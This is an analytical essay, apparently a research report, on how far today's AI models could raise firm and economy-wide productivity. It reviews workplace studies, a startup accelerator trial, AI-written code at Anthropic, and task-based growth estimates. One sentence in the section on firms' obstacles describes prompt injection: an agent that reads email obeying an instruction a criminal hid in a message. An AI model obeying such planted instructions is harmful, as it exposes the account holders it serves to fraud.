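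Permissions are easy to grant but expose the firm to losses. The wholesaler might let the model release payments of up to $500 and send larger ones to a person. A higher limit saves more staff time but increases the loss from a successful fraud.

Changing people's jobs takes managers' time and usually disrupts work for a while, but speeding up one step achieves little if the rest stays the same. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps, where doubling the speed of one step shortens the job by only 5%. It also describes FazeShift, a startup that handles incoming payments for businesses. Clerks usually do this work by copying data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program, a bank's website and an email account. FazeShift has AI run the whole eight-step sequence, and people deal only with the cases it flags.

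Checking is a running cost. If the wholesaler gets 1,000 invoices a week and a clerk spends three minutes checking each one, checking takes 50 hours a week. If the clerk checks only the 150 invoices that the model flags and a random 50 of the others, it takes ten. Nobody reads the remaining 800, so the firm discovers any mistakes in them later, if at all.

Somebody also has to bear the loss from those mistakes. The wholesaler can insure against it, absorb it or try to make the software supplier liable. Each option costs more if the model is wrong more often.

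Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was "widespread but shallow" and consisted mainly of subscriptions at most firms.

### An assistant for customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations. The employer introduced it in stages, so the study could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. According to AI Native Landscape, productivity rose by 15% on average and by 34% for novices. Novices gained the most because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods.

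The model belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so the 15% gain is out of date. The employer also kept a person answering each customer, so the figure measures only what an assistant added to existing work. The study didn't test a support desk where AI resolved routine queries alone, which might gain much more or might lose customers.

### The startup experiment

Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) comes closest to testing the prediction. They think firms struggle with AI mainly because they don't know where in their work it would be valuable, a difficulty the paper calls the mapping problem. They ran an online accelerator (a short training programme for new companies) and randomly assigned 255 startups to one version and 260 to another.

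*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that both groups of startups had the same access to frontier models and the same technical training. Each startup also got about $25,000 in credits and tools, according to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The groups differed in their weekly one-hour workshops. The control group studied ordinary entrepreneurship, such as how to define an ideal customer. The treated group studied companies that had reorganised around AI, including FazeShift, using diagrams of the work before and after the change.

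| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 on average, against 6.1 |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely to have some |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure is the most striking result, but also the least secure. The median startup had four people and the programme lasted about ten weeks, so the sums were small. The Harvard institute highlights one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few successes could account for much of the average. In *The Mapping Problem*, a set of reader's notes on the paper, thinkingaides reports that 46.6% of startups in the treated group had any revenue, compared with 48.1% in the control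 group. If these figures are right, the workshops helped some startups sell more but didn't help more of them start earning.

*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. One of the three primary outcomes is whether a startup was still operating six months after the programme. The paper could not report that outcome because it is dated 30 March 2026, less than six months after the workshops were due to end in mid-October 2025.

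They also estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over the 2.7 extra uses that treated startups found, this comes to about 1.9 times the revenue, which restates the main result rather than adding evidence. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses, but a case study might also give a founder a better business idea. Similarly, the fall in investment sought may not reflect lower costs from AI. One case study was about Ranger, a software-testing company that put off raising outside money, and founders may have copied that decision.

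The 12% rise in completed tasks is a better guide to productivity, because demand for labour didn't change. The extra tasks were internal, such as building the product or a financial model, and founders held no more meetings with customers or investors than the control group. But founders reported their own tasks, tasks vary in size, and according to thinkingaides, nobody measured the quality of the work.

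Even so, the experiment is good evidence that firms with the same models can get different results, and that many firms don't find the best uses without help. It fits the fixed-weights reading of a freeze, since both groups had the same models at the same time. It is weaker evidence about the wholesaler, because a team of four can change how it works over a weekend and has no twenty-year-old accounting system to connect.

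### Larger firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 software engineers at 500 established companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams. They dated adoption from when a company began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two coding assistants, and estimated how engineers' work changed afterwards.

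In preliminary results summarised by Jellyfish, engineers finished coding tasks faster, but their companies did not ship significantly more features. One reason may be that the companies kept the old division of work. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, sorted 17 million work items by type. Before AI adoption, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were the kind AI speeds up, mostly coding that needs little knowledge of the company. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point, so engineers did slightly more coding and no more planning.

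The deployment view predicts this result for a firm that buys a tool and changes nothing else, but so does the view that the models were too weak, and the study can't separate the two explanations. It also covers assistants that wait for instructions, not the coding agents that have since replaced much of their use. A statistically insignificant result is also compatible with a modest gain.

Arcolano's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports better results from newer data, covering more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Companies where over three-quarters of engineers used AI regularly shipped up to 56% more projects per engineer than those where under a quarter did. But the companies chose how much AI to use, and well-run ones may both adopt more and ship more. Arcolano works at Jellyfish, which sells to companies that want to measure AI's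 effect on productivity.

Outside software, researchers mostly know how much firms use AI, not what they produce with it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise up to March 2026. The product's output, measured in tokens, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, output rose almost fourfold, so about half the growth came from existing customers using it more.

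Use accelerated in early 2026 at firms that had adopted AI at quite different dates. A change that reached all of them at once, such as a better model or product, explains this more easily than each firm gradually learning where AI is useful. If learning were the cause, the firms that adopted earlier should have accelerated earlier.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared American public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and the median non-adopter $210 million. In earlier years, adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on overheads such as management and marketing, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in organisation. This is consistent with firms gaining more from AI when they have the managers and systems to use it, though the link with overheads was no longer statistically significant once the team excluded technology and research-heavy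 industries. The study did not measure productivity, and it was written by OpenAI employees and two academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

Two other studies link deeper integration to better results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better. *AI-Native Firms* (Koning and Hyunjin Kim, 2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer staff and flatter hierarchies, but investors valued them about as highly, which means about a third more value per employee. Neither study shows that integration caused these results, and valuations during an AI boom reflect investors' hopes more than firms' output.

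By contrast, the Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings, even in workplaces that had invested substantially in them. But the chatbots dated from 2023 and 2024, and output can rise without pay rising too, so the study doesn't rule out gains in output or larger effects from newer models.

### What experienced users get from the same model

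A firm can also get more from a model as its staff learn to use it. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and four after also controlling for the model, the type of use and the country.

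Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The long-time users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before six months. Both would make experience look more useful than it is, so the effect of practice alone is probably smaller than three to five points.

Experienced users were also more likely to work through a whole task with Claude instead of handing it over with a single instruction, which suggests that practice does not mainly teach people to delegate.

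Practice may matter more where people use AI all day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where programmers' output kept rising with accumulated use and did not clearly jump after any of three new model releases.

### What firms say is stopping them

In November 2026, *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) described a private dinner where personnel executives discussed this problem with the news site Axios present. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Others said they might have to redesign entire workflows. Banks were holding back because they feared hackers, or having to pay when an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want.

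The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (October 2026) describes a British study based on existing research and expert interviews. It reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, but only a quarter have changed how they work to make the most of it. The institute blames management more than technology. Bytes Technology Group, which commissioned the study, sells software to businesses and would benefit if firms agreed with the findings.

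Some of these obstacles would remain even if the model never made a mistake. The company with the $10 million bill would still have to find out where AI was worth using, and the wholesaler would still have to connect its systems and persuade its staff to work differently. Firms could remove these remaining obstacles with today's models if they spent enough time and money.

If the model made no errors, the wholesaler could stop checking invoices, and the bank would have little reason to fear unwanted purchases. A firm can reduce the costs of these errors with spending limits and spot checks, but the limits also reduce what it gains.

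Security depends partly on the firm and partly on the model. A bank can restrict which accounts an agent may touch, but an agent that reads email may still obey an instruction a criminal has hidden in a message. Managers' reluctance to delegate to AI also depends on both. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a study of 199 startup founders in which willingness to delegate mattered as much as beliefs about what the models could do, so better models alone might not persuade the reluctant founders.

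### The measured gain and the gain required

Some versions of the deployment view require larger gains from integration than others. The boldest says that today's models could take over most office work. If they took over 80% of the hours, each remaining hour of human work would produce five times as much. No study of a whole firm has found anything close to that. The startups that learned to reorganise completed 12% more tasks than those that had only access and training, and the valuations of AI-native firms imply only a third more per employee.

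The more modest claim is that full integration could match the computer boom, which added an extra 13% to output per hour over a decade. Suppose firms producing half of the economy's output could each gain 12% by redesigning their work, and that completed tasks are a fair measure of output. Total output would then rise by 6%, which is more than electrification added in a decade at its peak but less than half of what the computer boom added. If each firm gained a third instead, total output would rise by about 17%, a little more than in the computer boom. The Productivity Institute estimates that closing the gap between what AI could do for British firms and what it does now could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth, which comes to 5 to 7% over a decade.

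The 12% could easily understate the effect of full integration, since the startups had only a few hours of workshops and only weeks to act on them. It could also overstate the effect for most employers, who have older systems, more rules and more people to persuade. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment in a large company.

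## Software development, where integration has gone furthest

Companies that develop AI are the closest thing to large companies that have fully integrated it. Their programmers often get the newest models before release and can rebuild their own tools around them. Programmers elsewhere are also far ahead of most office workers in using AI. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If deployment is the main thing holding AI back, the gains in software development should already be large.

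### Forty-five times as much code

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The share of Anthropic's code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. In late 2025, Dario Amodei put it at 90% for most teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research replied in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase, was closer to 50%. It said Anthropic could get near 90% only by including scripts that people run once and throw away. The merged share has since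 risen: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts Claude's share above 80% in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic's engineers had access to its best models throughout, so slow adoption probably doesn't explain the flat years. Better models probably explain most of the rise, though some of it came from Claude Code, which is a scaffold rather than a model.

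### Why lines of code overstate output

When code costs almost nothing, people use it for less valuable work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

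Engineers also have to plan, review code and talk to colleagues. Suppose this other work took half their time in 2024 and coding took the other half, and that each line of code always needed the same amount of other work. Then even instant coding would only double their output of code, as a commenter pointed out under a post by METR's Thomas Kwa. For code to rise 45-fold in the same working hours, the human time spent on other work per line must have fallen to less than a twentieth of what it was. AI has taken over some of that work, including part of the reviewing, but much of the new code probably also matters less than the old or gets less attention.

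The same inflation is visible outside Anthropic. Programmers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, they and their agents were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. It's hard to believe that the output of useful software also grew fourteenfold.

### How much faster the research goes

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, a much lower figure than the code counts gave. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic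 staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of the work more systematically in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

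By this method, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the share was 1% in March, and that Claude collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own model supplied the ratings, so an outside check would be useful.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster staff work. If Claude completely took over a quarter of the work and didn't help with the rest, staff could get only about a third more done. Claude does help with most of the rest, so the actual gain should be larger.

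In an August report, Anthropic estimated that AI made its research as a whole significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. Less than a year earlier, Amodei had described teams as roughly ten times more productive.

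The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, measured on an index of capability tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

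Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. By that estimate, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

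Anthropic's revenue hasn't risen in step with the amount of code its engineers produce, though revenue is a poor measure of their productivity because it also depends on demand and on how many chips the company can get. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, code per engineer went from about eight times the 2024 level to 45 times, if both figures count the same thing. Revenue grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

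| What changed at Anthropic | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 | 2024 |
| Output as research staff judged it, March 2026 | 4 | The same work without AI |
| Research speed as the company judged it, August 2026 | Just under 2 | The same work without AI |
| Improvement of its models on tests, since October 2025 | 1.9 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
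| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 1.45 | The previous quarter |

A doubling of research speed could reflect a larger gain in what each person gets done, because experiments also need computing power. A team that designs three times as many experiments can't run them all with only slightly more chips. An ordinary software firm that isn't short of chips might therefore gain more from the same tools. Even so, Anthropic's results don't support its forecast that a 100-person firm could increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one if models stopped improving today. That would be a tenfold gain per employee, while the median guess among Anthropic's own researchers was fourfold.

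### Programmers elsewhere

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that the tools slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but still believed afterwards that it had sped them up.

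That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

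*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources on AI coding and divides the tools into three generations. The first, from 2021, completed the line a programmer was typing. From 2023 programmers could discuss code with a chatbot, and since 2025 agents have edited files and run tests by themselves. Early trials of the first generation found large gains on small, clear tasks. Programmers with GitHub Copilot finished about 55% faster in one trial, and a trial at Google found a gain of 21%. These tasks required far less knowledge of an existing system than METR's did, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

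Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more changes after Cursor made its agent the default. Merged changes are a better measure than lines of code because someone has at least accepted them, but they can be trivial too.

More code changes don't always mean more finished software. Farrag cites records from over 10,000 developers in which merged changes rose by 98% and review time by 91%, but the organisations delivered no more than before. Jellyfish's early data on coding assistants showed a similar pattern, though its later data showed better results.

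Farrag goes too far in concluding that dependable AI-written software is limited by how carefully people specify what they want, and not by what the models can do. Much of his evidence comes from the first two generations of tools, and models have since become better at handling vague requests. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude judge scored the sessions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a rise that large is hard to attribute to engineers writing better instructions.

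### What absorbs the gain

Suppose the wholesaler's programmer builds a web form where suppliers enter their invoices, so that freight always goes in the same field. Without AI, the job takes 40 hours:

- 8 hours asking the clerk, the warehouse foreman and a few suppliers what the form has to handle
- 18 hours writing the code
- 8 hours testing it on real invoices
- 4 hours for a colleague to review it
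- 2 hours putting it into service.

If an agent cuts the writing to 2 hours, the job takes 24 hours instead of 40, and the wholesaler gets about 67% more such jobs done in the same time. But if the colleague now needs 8 hours because nobody in the office wrote the code, the job takes 28 hours and the gain drops to 43%. Even if writing, testing and review took no time at all, the remaining 10 hours would limit the wholesaler to four times as many jobs as before.

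Those first 8 hours also matter more than before. If nobody mentions that one supplier bills in euros, an agent can build a form that rejects that supplier's invoices but passes every test the programmer thought of.

Firms notice the burden of review first. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, according to Fortune (2026). In an eight-hour day, that is about 20 minutes per change, including the time to decide what it should do. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck as its output of code grew, and it now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change first. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website, which is a substantial help but still misses most of them.

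When software takes less work to build, choosing what to build also becomes harder. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Another commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If that is typical, a team could write ten times as much code and launch only a few more products that anyone wants.

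AI may take over some of these decisions as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time in April 2026. The figure for Opus 4.5, the best model the previous November, was 51%. But when the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful as a second opinion, but a team that always followed its advice would give up many good decisions.

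### Whether other jobs could follow

Software suits agents better than most office work does, partly because a program can check much of the result. An agent can try something, see it fail and try again without asking anyone. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The agent's only feedback is the program's running time and a set of correctness checks, and few jobs provide feedback that is so easy to get.

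A programmer's materials are also already text that an agent can search, including the code, its history and the bug reports. Mistakes can usually be undone because programmers keep old versions, and they can try changes on a copy before customers see them. Programmers can fix their own tools, too. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, they can add a test or connect the agent to another system that afternoon, whereas an accounts clerk has to ask the IT department.

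An accounts office could acquire much of what software development already has. It could insist on electronic invoices and record deliveries by scanner. The clerk's routine matching is easy to program. The office could also test each new version of its agent, as programmers test code, on a thousand old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. Coding agents make these systems cheaper to build, and may let the clerk build some of them without a programmer.

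Making an agent's actions reversible is harder. A wholesaler can have an agent prepare payments and hold them for a day, but the wholesaler can't recall money already sent to a fraudster. Some jobs also have no quick test of success. A manager may not know for a year whether a marketing plan was any good, and by then other things will have affected sales.

Using ordinary office software has been another obstacle. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 computer jobs, half of which take a person more than about an hour and a half. As of July 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of them, according to Import AI. Agents struggled most when they had to track many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changing requirements, all of which are common in handling a disputed invoice. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The size of the improvement depends on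 whether that score includes partial credit, since Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when partly completed jobs counted. Either way, this obstacle is shrinking, but mainly because the models are getting better.

Sceptics can fairly argue that other occupations are likely to gain less from AI than software development. If AI has about doubled the speed of research at a company with expert users, automatic tests and early access to the best models, an insurance office is unlikely to gain more by buying the same models.

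But AI research may be a poor guide to routine work. Researchers are held back partly by having to decide which of many possible experiments to run, whereas an office that has to pay 1,000 invoices doesn't face that decision. If the office can check most of the invoices automatically, it could cut the hours they take by much more than half, even though it has no use for 45 times as many payments. The largest proportional savings might therefore come in repetitive work with a fixed amount to do, once firms have built automatic checks like those programmers already had.

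## From time saved on tasks to economic growth

Suppose invoice processing makes up 2% of a wholesaler's costs. If the accounts office halves the hours it spends on invoices, total costs fall by only 1%, because drivers, warehouse staff and managers cost as much as before. Economists use the same arithmetic to turn time saved on tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. Depending on the inputs, their estimates of the gains from AI range from less than 1% to about 20% over a decade.

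### Hulten's theorem

The arithmetic rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. To find the economy's gain in productivity, take each task's share of total cost, multiply it by the proportional saving on that task, and add up the results:

gain in TFP ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Here *s* is a task's share of total cost and *a* is the proportion by which its cost falls. A large saving on a task that accounts for little of the total cost therefore adds little. Weighting tasks this way can also give a higher estimate of AI's effect than counting them would. Anthropic found that people used Claude for only two of the nine tasks listed for data-entry workers, but one of them, reading documents and typing in their contents, takes up most of the job.

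The theorem is exact only for small savings, and it assumes that the economy already uses its resources efficiently. It gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity, so converting that rise into yearly growth requires an assumption about how long it takes.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, adapts the theorem to AI by multiplying four numbers. In one example, labour accounts for 60% of costs, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the times they do those tasks, and each use saves 36% of the time, or 0.45 in logarithms. The gain in TFP is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Labour productivity rises by more, because firms also invest more when their workers become more productive. The usual conversion divides the TFP gain by labour's 60% share, which gives about 5%.

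### Acemoglu's small number

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His draft of April 2024 put the gain in TFP at 0.71% over ten years. With rounded inputs, the calculation goes like this:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Within ten years, firms could profitably use it for about a quarter of those, or 5% of all tasks, as MIT Sloan reports.
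- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks.
- AI saves about a quarter of that labour cost.

Multiplying the last three numbers (0.05 × 0.57 × 0.25) gives 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the total for the decade, so it comes to only 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to less than 0.55% because the trials behind it had tested fairly easy tasks, and harder tasks depend more on context and have no clear measure of success. The published version of his paper gives a ceiling of 0.66% for TFP, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

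Later evidence has most directly challenged the estimates of how much time AI saves per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested AI on consulting, data analysis and management tasks and found gains about three times as large as earlier economy-wide estimates had assumed. Each year of progress in frontier models also cut the time needed by 8%. The paper projects an average productivity effect of 175% and multiplies it by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years.

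That result is too high if models stop improving, because the 175% relies on future models. The calculation also drops Acemoglu's assumption that only a quarter of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate, and it uses the increase in output per hour where the formula needs the percentage of time saved. If output per hour rises by 175%, a task that took 100 minutes takes 36, a saving of 64%. With 64% in the formula, the gain is about 7%. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, mostly because it assumes firms would find more tasks worth automating.

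### Anthropic's 1.8 points

In November 2025, Anthropic published the estimate that best fits the question of what today's models could do. It assumes that the models stay the same and that the whole American economy adopts them within ten years.

The company had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. On average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI saved 80% of that time. The savings varied widely. Claude estimated that users finished four and a half hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes, but that AI saved only 20% of the time needed to check diagnostic images.

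Anthropic then matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database and weighted each saving by the time workers spend on the task and by their wages. It assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. The total came to an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or 1.1 points of TFP growth. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain.

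Anthropic used logarithms, in which a fivefold speed-up counts as 1.61. Growth of 1.8 points a year adds up to about 0.18 over ten years. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 implies that the tasks AI speeds up make up only about 11% of paid work. The estimate therefore combines a very large time saving with a fairly small part of the economy, and both numbers are uncertain.

The 80% figure is probably too high. It leaves out the time users spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss, though many of those trials used older models. Anthropic also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the developers' own 0.50. But the test covered only how long people take without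 AI, so it can't confirm the 80% saving.

The 11% could be far too low. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in January 2026 with a million conversations, it counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of them, a cut-off it chose because the result matched the earlier 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Neither cut-off is obviously right. Including rarer tasks means assuming that if a few people use Claude for a task, everyone who does that task could save as much time. But excluding them leaves out tasks that people have barely begun to try, which are the ones that full integration should add.

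Anthropic's economists have since used a much smaller saving. For mid-2026, Korinek and his co-authors assume a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 per use, or 26 to 36% of the time, based on field trials and leading firms. That is about a quarter of the gain Claude estimated. Using it in place of the fivefold speed-up in the November calculation would reduce the 1.8 points to between 0.3 and 0.5. Firms that rebuilt their work around AI might save more, since some of the trials only added an assistant to existing jobs.

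### When the model fails

The November estimate treated every conversation as a success. In the January report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether it had completed each task, using data from just before the release of Opus 4.5. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chats but only 49% of requests through the API, which firms' own software uses to call the model.

Claude failed more often on longer tasks, especially through the API, where its success rate fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more. The rate crossed 50% at three and a half hours. In chat, it fell so slowly that the trend would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. One reason may be that a person in a chat can break the work into steps and correct Claude along the way. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so these rates don't show how well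 it would do on all the work in an office.

Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, which lowered its growth estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for the API.

This adjustment is fairly generous. Suppose Claude cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes and gets it right two times in three. If a failed attempt is worthless, someone has to spend another 90 minutes a third of the time, so the task takes 48 minutes on average. Anthropic's method gives only about 31. Treating failed attempts as worthless on every task would leave about 0.7 points a year for chat. The true figure probably lies in between, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful.

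Better models should narrow the gap. If today's models succeeded 90% of the time on the same tasks, Anthropic's method would give about 1.6 points. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks, so practice could also raise the figure. AI would have to save more time on each task or speed up a larger share of work for this method to give much more than 1.8 points.

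### One programmer, two answers

Even when a model is reliable, the tasks it speeds up depend on tasks it doesn't. Anthropic estimates that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI made that part five times faster and changed nothing else, their work would take about 18% less time.

If every project needs coding, testing and meetings in fixed proportions, a project that took 100 hours now takes 81.6, with 4.6 for the code and 77 for the other work. The programmer therefore produces about 23% more.

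The gain is larger if extra code can partly replace other work. For instance, a programmer might build three rough versions of a feature and let customers choose, instead of spending a week planning one. If the programmer still spends 23% of the time on code and the extra code is useful in this way, output rises by about 45%, to 5^0.23 times its old level.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, the elasticity is the percentage by which people use more of it relative to that other work. At zero, the proportions are fixed. At one, people do so much more of the cheaper task that its share of their time stays the same. For the programmer, with an elasticity of σ (other than one) and time moving freely between tasks:

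new output ÷ old output = (0.77 + 0.23 × 5^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

| Elasticity | Extra output when coding is five times faster | Share of time then spent on code | Extra output if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 6% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 12% | 69% |
| 1 | 45% | 23% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 65% | 40% | No limit |

For small savings, the elasticity hardly matters. If AI cut coding time by only 5%, output would rise by about 1.2% whether the elasticity was zero or one. The elasticity matters so much here because the saving is 80%, far larger than the savings for which Hulten's theorem is exact.

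Anthropic's figures of 1.0 to 1.2 points assume an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an allowance for failures, the company got 0.8 points a year for chat and 0.6 for the API. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no allowance for failures, it got 2.2 to 2.6 points.

The figures for an elasticity of 0.5 are more pessimistic than they look, because Anthropic's formula weights each task by the time people spent on it before AI. For the programmer, the formula gives a gain of 23%, the same as fixed proportions, whereas the table gives 31%. But the figures are optimistic in another respect, because Anthropic applied the lower elasticity only to tasks within an occupation and so ignored bottlenecks between occupations, such as the wholesaler's lorry deliveries.

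### Weak links and O-rings

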